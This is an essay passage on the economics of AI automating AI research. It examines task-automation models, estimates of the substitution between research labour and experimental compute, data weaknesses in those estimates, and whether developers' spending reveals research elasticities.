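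But automating more tasks speeds up progress only if the machines are good enough. If machines barely beat people on cost, extending them to every remaining task leaves the rate of progress unchanged. If they instead do half of all tasks for a third of the budget, extending them to the rest at the same productivity would raise the rate of progress 2.25-fold. A shortage of AI labour can also limit the gains from automation, and in Tadepalli's example it means that raising α beyond 0.8 changes nothing.

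Benjamin Jones expects the limits to vary by field. Superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking. It would speed up drug development and particle physics less, because they depend on experiments. Jones is also a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which includes scenarios for several fields. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would be about double with current AI capabilities and at most 15 to 16 times as high if AI did every non-physical step. These scenarios depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

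### How strong the bottlenecks are

Tadepalli writes that nobody has estimated σ for AI and human labour in AI research. He takes a central value of 0.61 from a model of how AI might automate the wider economy and tries values from 0 to 0.83.

In the worked example, this uncertainty affects current research output less than future output. With α at 0.5 and 4,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labour, R is 2,000 if σ = 0 and about 3,800 if σ = 0.83. The ceiling on R is 2,000 if σ = 0 and about 59,000 if σ = 0.83. A developer could therefore observe its current output quite accurately and still know little about how much research unlimited AI labour would produce.

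Benjamin Jones offers some evidence for a value near 0.5. A 2019 study he co-wrote estimated how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the median field had a bottleneck parameter of about −1. But that estimate is based on differences between people on a team, and differences between tasks may not work the same way. Jones also cites Amdahl's law in computing, which says that a system's speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts.

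His other argument is that a computer does in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't progressed at anything like that rate. This is persuasive about calculation, which is one task among many. It is less persuasive about AI that improves on many tasks at once, a case that depends on α in the model.

Survey evidence from scientists fits the idea that research tasks are complementary. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output, as one would expect if AI sped up the early stages of research but not the later ones. However, these are self-reports from scientists in general, and we can't use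 them to determine whether σ is 0.3 or 0.8.

### Measuring the automated share

The model is also hard to apply because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. The closest attempt comes from Anthropic. According to Tadepalli, its researchers divided the company's model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic published only aggregate shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks people still do.

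One of those shares was widely reported. Anthropic's AI model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). This share differs from α, which counts every task AI can do, including those that people still choose to do themselves. People may also contribute to the work Claude leads. If α were nevertheless 0.26, unlimited AI labour could raise research output by at most 83 per cent at σ = 0.5.

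Benjamin Jones suggests using benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. PaperBench, from 2025, splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 steps that can be graded separately. The best system at the time scored 21 per cent. That score is old, but grading each step separately would let researchers compare the cost and success of people and AI on each one. Jones warns that benchmark scores are usually simple averages, which overstate a system's usefulness in research where one failed step can ruin the result.

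### Quality, quantity and shared work

Tadepalli's criticism of the standard growth equation partly applies to his own model. He rejects the idea that many weak researchers can replace a strong one across research as a whole, but accepts it within each task. In his model, an AI system that writes better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, just as if it wrote the same code more cheaply.

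This is a fair approximation for some tasks. If an automatic test can tell whether a program works, a developer can run a weak system many times and keep the attempt that passes. Choosing a research direction is different because no quick test can pick out the best of a thousand mediocre proposals. Tadepalli acknowledges that AI with better judgement than any human researcher would count in his model only as an efficiency gain on that task. If better choices also made every later experiment more productive, the model would understate their value.

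Perfect substitution also means that an automated task needs no human help. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. So people often remain involved in tasks that AI can do.

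This can lower R considerably. Suppose that, at α = 0.6, 200 of the 1,000 researchers have to check AI's work and their checking adds nothing to it. Only 800 are left for the other human-only tasks, and R falls from 4,000 to about 3,450. Checking would itself be a human-only task, and it would grow with the amount of AI labour.

The model also gives AI the same productivity on every task it can do. A task goes from impossible for AI to fully automated in one step, which is why raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 has such a large effect. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) lets the productivity of both machines and people differ by task. When machines improve gradually, a firm switches a task to them when the costs are equal, so it gains nothing at the switch itself and benefits only afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people.

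That gain can still be very large. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks in US private business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate depends on a measure of past automation that they got by querying ChatGPT and call "heroic". Their result suggests that an AI developer might see the gains from a rise in α gradually rather than at once. In Tadepalli's example at α = 0.5, however, human-only work is so scarce that AI would be worth using on a new task even at one sixteenth of its usual productivity.

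### Researchers who can't change tasks

In Tadepalli's model, every researcher can do every task equally well, so when AI takes over data cleaning, the people who did it move at once to designing experiments. The benefit of automation depends on this move because it concentrates human effort on the remaining tasks.

Suppose instead that, at α = 0.5, half of the researchers can work only on tasks that AI can also do. Each human-only task then gets 10 researchers instead of 20, and R is 1,800 instead of 3,200. A specialist in human-only tasks has a marginal product of 3.24, compared with 0.04 for a specialist in automated tasks. The original model describes only the average researcher's value, so it would not show this gap.

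Restrepo allows for such differences in skill. If compute is the limiting factor, people move gradually out of automated work and wages change smoothly, but wages can jump if better algorithms suddenly make a task automatable. When AI becomes able to do a group's last remaining task, that group loses its scarcity premium all at once. Within an AI developer, a rise in α could therefore make some researchers much more valuable while others lose most of their value, well before the average peaks.

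### Assignment and experiments

Tadepalli assumes that developers assign people and AI to tasks in the best way, but doesn't test whether real developers do. This assumption greatly affects R. At α = 0.6, a developer that left its researchers spread evenly over all 100 tasks, instead of moving them to the work that AI can't do, would get an R of about 2,090. With the same people, chips and AI systems, it could get 4,000.

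Data on how scientists use AI offer only indirect evidence. The Anthropic study covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. According to PyTorchKR's summary, scientists used Claude far more, relative to the time each task takes, on the tasks that suited AI best, which is broadly what good assignment would look like. They used it little for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks that surveyed researchers considered most important. AI may be worse at those tasks, or scientists may be slow to hand them over, and usage data alone can't show which. The sessions also come from individual subscribers, who don't allocate a large staff or a shared stock of chips.

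In the example, 1,000 researchers and AI equivalent to another 4,000 can produce five times as much research as the people alone, but only because the model leaves out experimental compute, so nobody has to wait for chips to test an idea.

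## Can researchers substitute for experimental compute?

In that example, AI raised the labour available for research from 1,000 researcher-equivalents to 5,000. How much a developer gains from this depends on how productive the added labour can be without more experimental compute. Tadepalli sets this question aside. His σ of 0.61 describes how well one research task replaces another, whereas a compute bottleneck depends on the σ between labour as a whole and experimental compute.

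Suppose that labour and experimental compute have equal weights and that research output was 1,000 without AI. If labour then increases fivefold while compute stays the same, the new output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. Output rises to about 2,700 if σ is 2.58 and to about 1,670 if σ is 0.5, but stays at 1,000 if σ is zero. Whitfill and Wu, who made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier developers, got 2.58 from one version of their model and roughly zero from the other.

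### Small experiments and large ones

Careful researchers can need fewer and smaller experiments, and some improvements require almost no experiments. For example, if a new method performs exactly the same calculation in less time, researchers don't have to train a model to check that the answers are still right.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute behind 36 innovations used in two openly published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine of them took almost no operations. The experiments behind the Transformer, the 2017 design that underlies modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. By Epoch AI's low estimate, the final training run of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took 250,000 times as many operations. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would still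 have been possible if everyone had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

The case against substitution is that an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. In Barnett's own data, the compute used to develop a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost no operations. The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations.

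Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. This leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals are higher. But the researchers who developed these innovations had plenty of compute, and they might have managed with smaller tests if they'd had less.

### Estimating substitution from prices

Whitfill and Wu look at how developers changed their mix of chips and staff as chips became cheaper. If a developer obtains its chosen amount of research at the lowest cost, its experimental compute per researcher is

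E/L = [(a/(1−a))·(w/r)]^σ

Here w is the cost of a researcher, r is the price of a unit of compute, and a is the weight on compute in the CES function, which the general formula earlier wrote as γ. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope σ:

ln(E/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln(a/(1−a))

If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a developer with a σ of 2.58 ends up with about 380 times as much compute per researcher as before. With a σ of 0.5 it ends up with about three times as much, and with a σ of zero the amount per researcher stays the same.

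The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 firm-years, but those ranges add up to 25. They gathered the variables from different sources.

| Variable | Source | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Total headcount from PitchBook, a company database | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
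| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up by year | A year without a major model matches the year before |
| Experimental compute | One third of training compute | A press report about OpenAI in 2024 holds for every firm and year |
| Wages | Financial statements for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job adverts, pay websites and news reports | Salary is 40 per cent of total pay |
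| Price of compute | Epoch AI's data on chip rental prices, converted to a price per operation | Guesses about which chips each firm used in each year |

The regression gives each firm its own constant, so permanent differences between firms don't affect the slope. It also treats all research labour before 2025 as human. Whitfill and Wu consider this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

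### One dataset, two answers

With the data in this form, σ is 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. But the model assumes that a researcher needs no more compute when the models under study get bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest model. The number of such experiments a developer can run is

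N = x·E/T

where T is training compute and x measures how far small tests can stand in for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With N in place of E in the production function, the equation becomes

ln(E/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln T

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more near-frontier experiments.

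A hypothetical case shows how the same facts can give both answers. Wages stay the same, the price of compute falls tenfold, training runs grow 100-fold, and the developer ends up with 100 times as much experimental compute per researcher. If the input is measured in raw compute, σ is 2, because a tenfold fall in price led to a 100-fold increase in compute per researcher. If the input is measured in experiments, σ is zero, because each experiment now costs ten times as much (100 times the compute at a tenth of the price) and the developer still runs as many per researcher as before.

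The disagreement is therefore about how fast the necessary size of an experiment grows. In the raw-compute version it doesn't grow at all, and in the other version it grows as fast as final training runs. Barnett's figure of 2.5-fold a year is between these if training runs grew about as fast as OpenAI's computing power, which has recently grown fourfold a year. That comparison is rough, because the innovations Barnett studied are mostly older and come from published work.

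Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on different samples and with different methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | Firm-years | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
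| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to predict relative prices | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Something else, such as a general rise in researchers' productivity, could have pushed up both wages and compute per researcher. To address this, the estimate in the last row uses only the part of the price change that local pay for skilled workers predicts.

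The results are qualitatively similar only in the right-hand column, although the paper describes them all that way. In the raw-compute column, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards is above 1, but its standard error is too large to rule out a value below 1.

### What each value implies on fixed compute

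Whitfill and Wu also work out what σ means for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. They start from the moment when AI can fully replace human researchers. After that, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Experimental compute stays constant. The growth equation then gives three cases.

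| σ | Growth rate of A is eventually proportional to | Growth keeps rising if |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A^(−β) | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | A^((1−a)λ−β) | (1−a)λ > β |
| Above 1 | A^(λ−β) | λ > β |

When σ is below 1, fixed experimental compute caps R. Once R is near that cap, adding AI researchers barely raises it, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Growth could keep rising only if β were negative, meaning each percentage gain made the next one easier. In that case, a constant human staff would already have been enough to accelerate growth, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

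If σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but limited compute still slows research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute made up 59 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, and takes two thirds as its central value for a. A 1 per cent rise in AI labour then raises R by only a third of a per cent, so the return to research, λ/β, has to exceed 3, compared with 1 if σ is above 1.

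The sharp break at σ = 1 applies to the very long run. With equal weights and a σ of 0.89, the ceiling on R is about 270 times its starting level. A developer could see years of faster progress before the bottleneck had much effect.

When Whitfill and Wu posted an early version online, a reader objected that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If A doubles, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers and, on the same chips, twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs double, so whatever σ is, R doubles and the condition becomes λ > β. This is a serious objection to the raw-compute version. However, experiments consist mostly of training and AI labour consists of inference, and better algorithms may not reduce the compute needed for both at the same rate. If σ is below 1, slower progress in one would limit the gains from the other.

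The objection is weaker when researchers need near-frontier experiments. As Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms improve experiments and final training runs in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. A developer could avoid this by keeping its models' capabilities constant and training them with less and less compute. Its experiments would then need less compute too, at least for a while.

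### Weaknesses in the data

The 1:3 ratio of experimental to training compute is the least reliable number in the study. It is based on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. If the cost was spread over two years, as Epoch AI assumes, OpenAI would have used $2 billion of research compute in 2024, and the ratio would be 2:3.

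A larger mismatch concerns what "training" means. The $3 billion can't have gone only to final training runs, which cost about $0.5 billion, yet Whitfill and Wu apply the ratio to the compute of released models, which is final-run compute. According to later figures from Denain and Wu (the same Wu), the rest of OpenAI's R&D compute cost 9.4 times as much as its final runs, compared with 7.1 times at Z.ai and 3.4 times at MiniMax. For OpenAI, the assumed ratio is therefore too low by a factor of about 28 in dollars, or closer to 14 in operations if experiments use their chips half as efficiently as final runs do.

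Another reader of the early version made the same point using OpenAI's spending. The method implies that the company's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but OpenAI is known to have spent at least $1 billion.

A constant error of this kind does not bias the estimate of σ, because multiplying experimental compute by 28 in every year moves the line up without changing its slope. But the estimate is biased if the true ratio of experimental to training compute drifted while compute was getting cheaper. For example, if wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute and the ratio also rose tenfold, the raw-compute estimate of σ would be too low by 1. If the ratio instead fell tenfold, the estimate would be too high by 1. Nobody outside the companies knows which way the ratio moved between 2014 and 2024.

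The problem is worse for the near-frontier estimate. Since E is always a third of T, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. This alone explains much of the regression's close fit (an R² of 0.98). Only headcount is left to determine σ. An estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, headcount was 0.1 per cent higher when wages were 1 per cent higher relative to the price of compute. This is weak evidence about whether experiments limit research. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of E to T has changed much.

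The headcounts also include staff who do no research. If the number of these staff grew faster than the number of researchers after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, compute per researcher rose more than measured, and the σ estimated from raw compute is too low.

Company accounts provide wages for only 13 of the firm-years. The other wages are estimates for mid-level research scientists, while the accounts give an average over all employees. OpenAI's wage data change source after 2018, so some of the apparent change in its wages may come from the switch.

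Even with perfect data, 27 observations from four firms could not give a firm answer. Relative prices and compute per researcher both rose over the decade, and the regression has no control for a trend common to all firms. Developers also bought more chips because they learned that larger models work better, but the raw-compute version treats this as a response to falling prices. The standard errors are calculated by grouping observations by firm, which tends to understate uncertainty when there are only four groups. When Whitfill and Wu allow for their own guesswork about the data, the standard error on the 2.58 estimate roughly doubles to 0.66, and the one on the −0.10 estimate rises to 0.42.

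Finally, the model treats all labour as alike, so it can describe only what happens when a developer hires more people of the kind it already has. AI systems that do research might think much faster than people or have better judgement, and those qualities might save compute in ways that hiring more people doesn't. Developers could hardly buy such labour between 2014 and 2024, so their spending contains no information about it.

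The paper doesn't establish which of its two versions is correct. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct. By September 2026, Whitfill and Wu had co-written a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive.

### Does the history of AI rule out strong complements?

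Another approach is to ask which values of σ could have produced the last decade or so of AI research. This approach began with *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The essay considers a σ of about 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up algorithmic progress only about 30-fold.

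One critic replied online that such ceilings don't fit the historical record. The critic estimates that compute available for experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet started the current era of AI, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour would have become a hard limit long ago, and developers would have little use for more chips.

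Suppose compute and labour had equal weights in 2012, and compute then grew 100-million-fold and labour 3,000-fold. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, compute's share of a cost-minimising developer's research budget would have fallen from 50 per cent to 0.003 per cent. With a σ of 0.83, it would have fallen to 11 per cent. But compute made up more than 60 per cent of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, even counting stock awards as pay.

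The critic also pointed out that the function has no natural starting point. A company with modern data centres and a single slow researcher, if it assumed equal weights and strong complementarity, would conclude that a billion brilliant researchers could make it only a few times faster. Real developers, with thousands of researchers, are already far more than a few times faster than that company would be. The critic therefore saw no reason why the limit should be just above the number of researchers that developers employ now.

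The essay's author answered that the one-researcher company would know it was short of people, because it would have no use for more chips. Real developers pay heavily for both talent and chips, so neither can be a hard limit yet, and roughly equal weights are a fair description of the present. This seems a good answer to the puzzle about starting points, but it doesn't explain the spending record, and the author accepted that the history counts against strong complementarity between labour and raw compute. Better software tools could reconcile strong complementarity with that record, since headcount understates the growth of labour if tools have made each researcher more productive, but the tools would have to account for a factor of more than 10,000.

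The author thought a version based on near-frontier experiments was much more plausible. Final training runs have grown about as fast as total compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run has changed little. Labour at frontier developers has grown perhaps 100-fold, or perhaps only tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. This version also explains why developers spend so much on chips, since they have to buy more each year to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

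If labour and experiments start with equal weights and σ is about 0.7, a tenfold increase in effective labour with a constant number of experiments raises the elasticity of R with respect to experiments from 0.5 to 0.72. This is close to the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill infer from OpenAI's spending. From that point, even unlimited labour could raise R by only a further factor of 2.3. The match gives some support to the near-frontier version, but the inputs are one person's rough guesses and other combinations would fit as well.

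In their best reply, the critic described another imaginary company. It has OpenAI's chips, but its employees think ten times more slowly, and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Under the near-frontier version, this company should have more compute than it can use, and anyone who believes in strong complementarity has to accept that extra chips would be nearly worthless to it. The essay's author agreed that this is hard to believe, because slow researchers could still use computers to search automatically through many designs, or run every test at full size.

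Time might also be a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill point out that researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. No number of researchers could produce unlimited progress in five minutes. A model that includes only compute and labour leaves out this limit, which would apply even if σ were well above 1.

### Testing substitution directly

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more theory and more statistical analysis of existing data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments. They mainly propose assigning researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much researchers with each budget improve the algorithms. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the spending data, in which compute, wages and beliefs about scaling all changed together.

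Varying only the compute budget would show the elasticity of R with respect to compute. To estimate σ, the experiment would also have to vary labour. With equal weights on labour and compute, a team four times as large as another but with the same compute should produce 1.6 times as much research if σ is 0.5, twice as much if σ is 1 and 2.3 times as much if σ is 2.58. These differences are small compared with the usual differences between research teams, so a convincing test would need many teams and a good measure of research output.

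Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. This would help decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, because near-frontier experiments are unnecessary if small tests reliably predict large results. Other experiments would separate gains due to better training data from gains due to better algorithms. But checking whether an improvement works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a handful of companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the matter, since researchers would still have to put the results into models that might be wrong.

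In 2026, researchers built several tests in which AI agents do research on a limited compute budget. *RSIGym* (2026) comes closest to the design that Ho and Whitfill had in mind. It counts generating data, training models and evaluating them against an agent's budget, and stops the agent when the budget runs out. An experimenter can change the budget and hold everything else fixed to measure how the results of one kind of AI researcher change with compute.

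*TasteVal* (2026) compares the judgement of AI systems with that of human experts on a fixed budget. The AI researcher has 40 hours on a single H100 chip and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. It chooses the experiments and interprets them, while a separate agent writes the code. If a researcher with better judgement gets a higher score from the same 40 hours, the difference directly measures how far good choices can replace compute.

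Some early results suggest that AI agents have been poor at allocating compute among experiments. *MLS-Bench* (2026) let five agents divide a limited amount of compute among experiments of different sizes. Their results were generally worse than under a fixed procedure, even though they had more options. Adding labour of that quality would not save much compute, whatever σ is for human researchers. The test dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

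*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that AI coding agents tended to score higher in runs that used more of their compute budget. Across 312 runs, with the agent and the underlying model held fixed, the rank correlation between compute used and score was 0.55. An agent may keep going when its search is succeeding, so the correlation doesn't show that extra compute caused the better scores. Even in runs that used less than a quarter of the budget, agents completed all 40 experiments they were allowed by choosing methods that needed less compute.

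All of these tests are far smaller than a frontier developer's research programme, and none of them varies labour and compute together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating only the current elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to AI capabilities, rather than the whole production function. This elasticity is enough to forecast the next step of progress, and a developer might be able to measure it directly. It could fall if experiments become the limiting input. To see whether this is happening, they want developers to publish their spending on experimental compute over time, broken down by area of research.

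## Do developers spend so as to maximise research output?

Spending figures reveal how much experiments limit research only if developers choose their inputs well. Economists who read elasticities off a developer's budget make four assumptions:

- The developer obtains its chosen amount of research at the lowest possible cost.
- It pays a fixed price for each input, however much it buys.
- It can change the amount of each input freely.
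- Doubling every input doubles research output, R.

If all four hold, each input's share of research spending equals the elasticity of R with respect to that input.

### From budgets to elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues derive this in a few lines. Suppose a developer buys amounts X of several inputs at prices p and wants to reach a given R as cheaply as possible. At the cheapest mix, every input i satisfies

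p_i = μ·(∂R/∂X_i)

where μ, the cost of one more unit of research, is the same for every input because the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount to R.

Multiplying both sides by X_i and dividing by total spending gives the input's cost share:

S_i = p_i·X_i / Σ p_j·X_j = (∂R/∂X_i)·X_i / Σ (∂R/∂X_j)·X_j

When doubling every input doubles R, the sum in the last denominator equals R by Euler's theorem. The cost share is then (∂R/∂X_i)·(X_i/R), which is the elasticity of R with respect to X_i.

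The assumption that doubling every input doubles R is the least troublesome of the four, because adjusting λ can correct for a shortfall. If doubling every input multiplied R by only 1.6, for example, an economist could raise R to the power 1.47, so that the result doubles, and reduce λ to match. This works as long as returns to scale don't depend on the mix of inputs.

To get the growth rate of R, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth rate of each input by its elasticity, then put the cost share in its place:

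g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E + S_K·g_K

The subscripts stand for human researchers, experimental compute and research inference compute. Ho and Whitfill apply a version with only labour and compute to OpenAI after November 2022. They estimate that compute grew at a continuously compounded rate of 1.3 a year (3.7-fold) and staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). With two thirds of the weight on compute, R grew at about 1.15 a year (3.2-fold).

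This estimate of past growth barely depends on the weights, because both inputs grew quickly. With only 30 per cent of the weight on compute, R would still have grown 2.7-fold a year. The weights matter far more when only one input grows. For example, labour would grow alone if a developer added AI researchers but kept experimental compute fixed.

The unit used to measure compute has a much larger effect on the estimate, and accurate cost shares would not correct for the wrong unit. If the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, and that number stays constant, only the labour term is left in the formula. R then grew about 1.3-fold a year by the same OpenAI figures.

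Cunningham and colleagues also give a version that needs no data on input quantities, in which the growth of R equals the growth of total research spending minus the growth of input prices, again weighted by cost shares. They note that no standard price index fits AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages don't.

Compute has not been getting cheaper lately. *硅谷AI现状*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites figures from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis in which the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A developer that paid these rents and spent two thirds of its research budget on compute would have needed about a quarter more money to do the same research, even if wages stayed constant.

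### What the last chip costs

The derivation uses one price for each input. In practice the last chip a developer buys may cost more or less than its average chip, and the cost of the last one is what matters for the choice between chips and people. Let m be the ratio of the last unit's cost to the average cost in the accounts. The elasticity is then

m_i·S_i / Σ m_j·S_j

The simple result holds when m is 1 for every input. These illustrations assume the accounts show two thirds of research spending going to compute, and show how far departures from m = 1 would move the elasticity from that share.

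| Situation | Elasticity of R to compute |
|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | 0.67 |
| A bulk discount makes the last chip 20% cheaper than the average one | 0.62 |
| The last chip costs 50% more than the average one | 0.75 |
| The developer would pay double for another chip but can't get one | 0.80 |
| The last researcher costs 20% more than the average one | 0.63 |
| A quarter of the pay recorded as research is for product work | 0.73 |

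A developer's cost shares can equal its elasticities even though Nvidia has market power. Whitfill and Wu note that the market for AI chips isn't competitive because Nvidia has such a large share of it, and Ho and Whitfill say that elasticities equal cost shares if markets are competitive. But the derivation needs only a buyer that can't affect the price. If Nvidia charged every customer five times its own costs, a developer would buy fewer chips, but the developer's cost shares would still equal its elasticities. The equality fails when the price depends on how much the developer orders, or when Nvidia decides who gets chips by some means other than price.

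Bulk discounts are one such case. To correct for them, economists need to know how the discount changes with order size, which chip sellers don't publish. Partnerships make prices even harder to interpret. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also supplies it with compute, so the price of that compute may depend partly on the value of the investment.

Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts, which made up about half of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, suggest the opposite. If the short-term price was double the long-term price, and the short-term chips were the ones Anthropic could most easily have done without, its last chip cost 1.5 times its average chip. Compute's share of its costs would then understate the elasticity of its research to compute.

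### Contracts, queues and hiring

A developer can choose the cheapest mix of inputs only if it can change that mix, and compute is difficult to increase or reduce. According to 华尔街见闻, some cloud providers now ask start-ups for multi-year contracts, payment of up to 30 per cent in advance and a guarantor. A company that signs has to guess its needs years ahead. If it guesses too low, it may find no more chips to rent, since much of the new capacity that large companies have promised doesn't exist yet.

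Companies sometimes can't get more compute even when they are willing to pay for it. Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, cites a Financial Times report that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because Google lacked the capacity to meet demand. Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure model use. A company that would like to buy more at the going price but can't is paying less for the last unit than that unit is worth to it.

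Other developers have too much compute. After conversations with people who buy and sell chips, The Information asked in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* whether some developers had committed to more servers than they needed. For those companies, the last chip is worth less than it costs. The error in cost shares can therefore be in either direction and can change from year to year at the same company.

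Researchers often describe compute as the scarce input. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that laboratories are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. If that is true, it is evidence against free adjustment. A developer that could freely buy both inputs would spend until the last dollar added the same amount to R whether it went on chips or on people, so it would not be short of one more than the other.

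New researchers need training and supervision from experienced staff, a hiring cost that their wages don't include. If each new researcher took up a fifth of a colleague's time in their first year, a developer that grew from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 in a year would lose the work of 200 people. The last researcher hired would then cost about 20 per cent more than their payroll cost in that year, and less if the developer spread the cost over several years. An effect of this size changes the elasticities only modestly. A limit on how many new people managers could absorb would matter more, because the developer would then stop hiring well before extra researchers stopped being useful.

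### Unequal researchers and very large pay

The formula treats research labour as one input with one price, but some researchers cost thousands of times as much as others. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, from a company he had founded. That is more than half of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute that year. Such a payment may not be recorded as wages, so labour's measured share could omit it.

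Unequal pay is compatible with cost minimisation. If a developer pays each researcher in proportion to what that person adds, labour's total share still equals the elasticity of R to an increase in every kind of research labour at once. But nobody can double the supply of the most experienced researchers. Suppose a developer pays ten people $50 million each and 990 people $500,000 each. The ten cost $500 million and the 990 cost $495 million, so the elasticity of R to the work of the 990 is only about half of what labour's share suggests. A forecaster modelling AI systems that can replace the 990 but not the ten should use the lower figure.

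When being slightly ahead brings in many more customers, a developer might also make a large offer partly to keep a researcher away from a rival. That part of the pay adds nothing to R, so counting it as research spending overstates labour's elasticity.

Stock makes pay harder to measure over time. Whitfill and Wu assume that salaries are 40 per cent of total pay, and note that the exact share doesn't affect their estimate if it stays constant. At OpenAI in 2025, base salaries were about $1.1 billion, or around 14 per cent of total pay including stock and benefits. If salaries were 40 per cent of total pay in some earlier year, the ratio of total pay to salaries has almost tripled since then.

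Many employees also work on products, so labour's share of research spending depends on how much of their pay counts as research. If 60 per cent of OpenAI's staff costs, including stock, go to research, labour's share is 26 to 39 per cent. It would be 19 to 30 per cent if 40 per cent of staff costs went to research, and 32 to 46 per cent if 80 per cent did.

### Rationing inside developers

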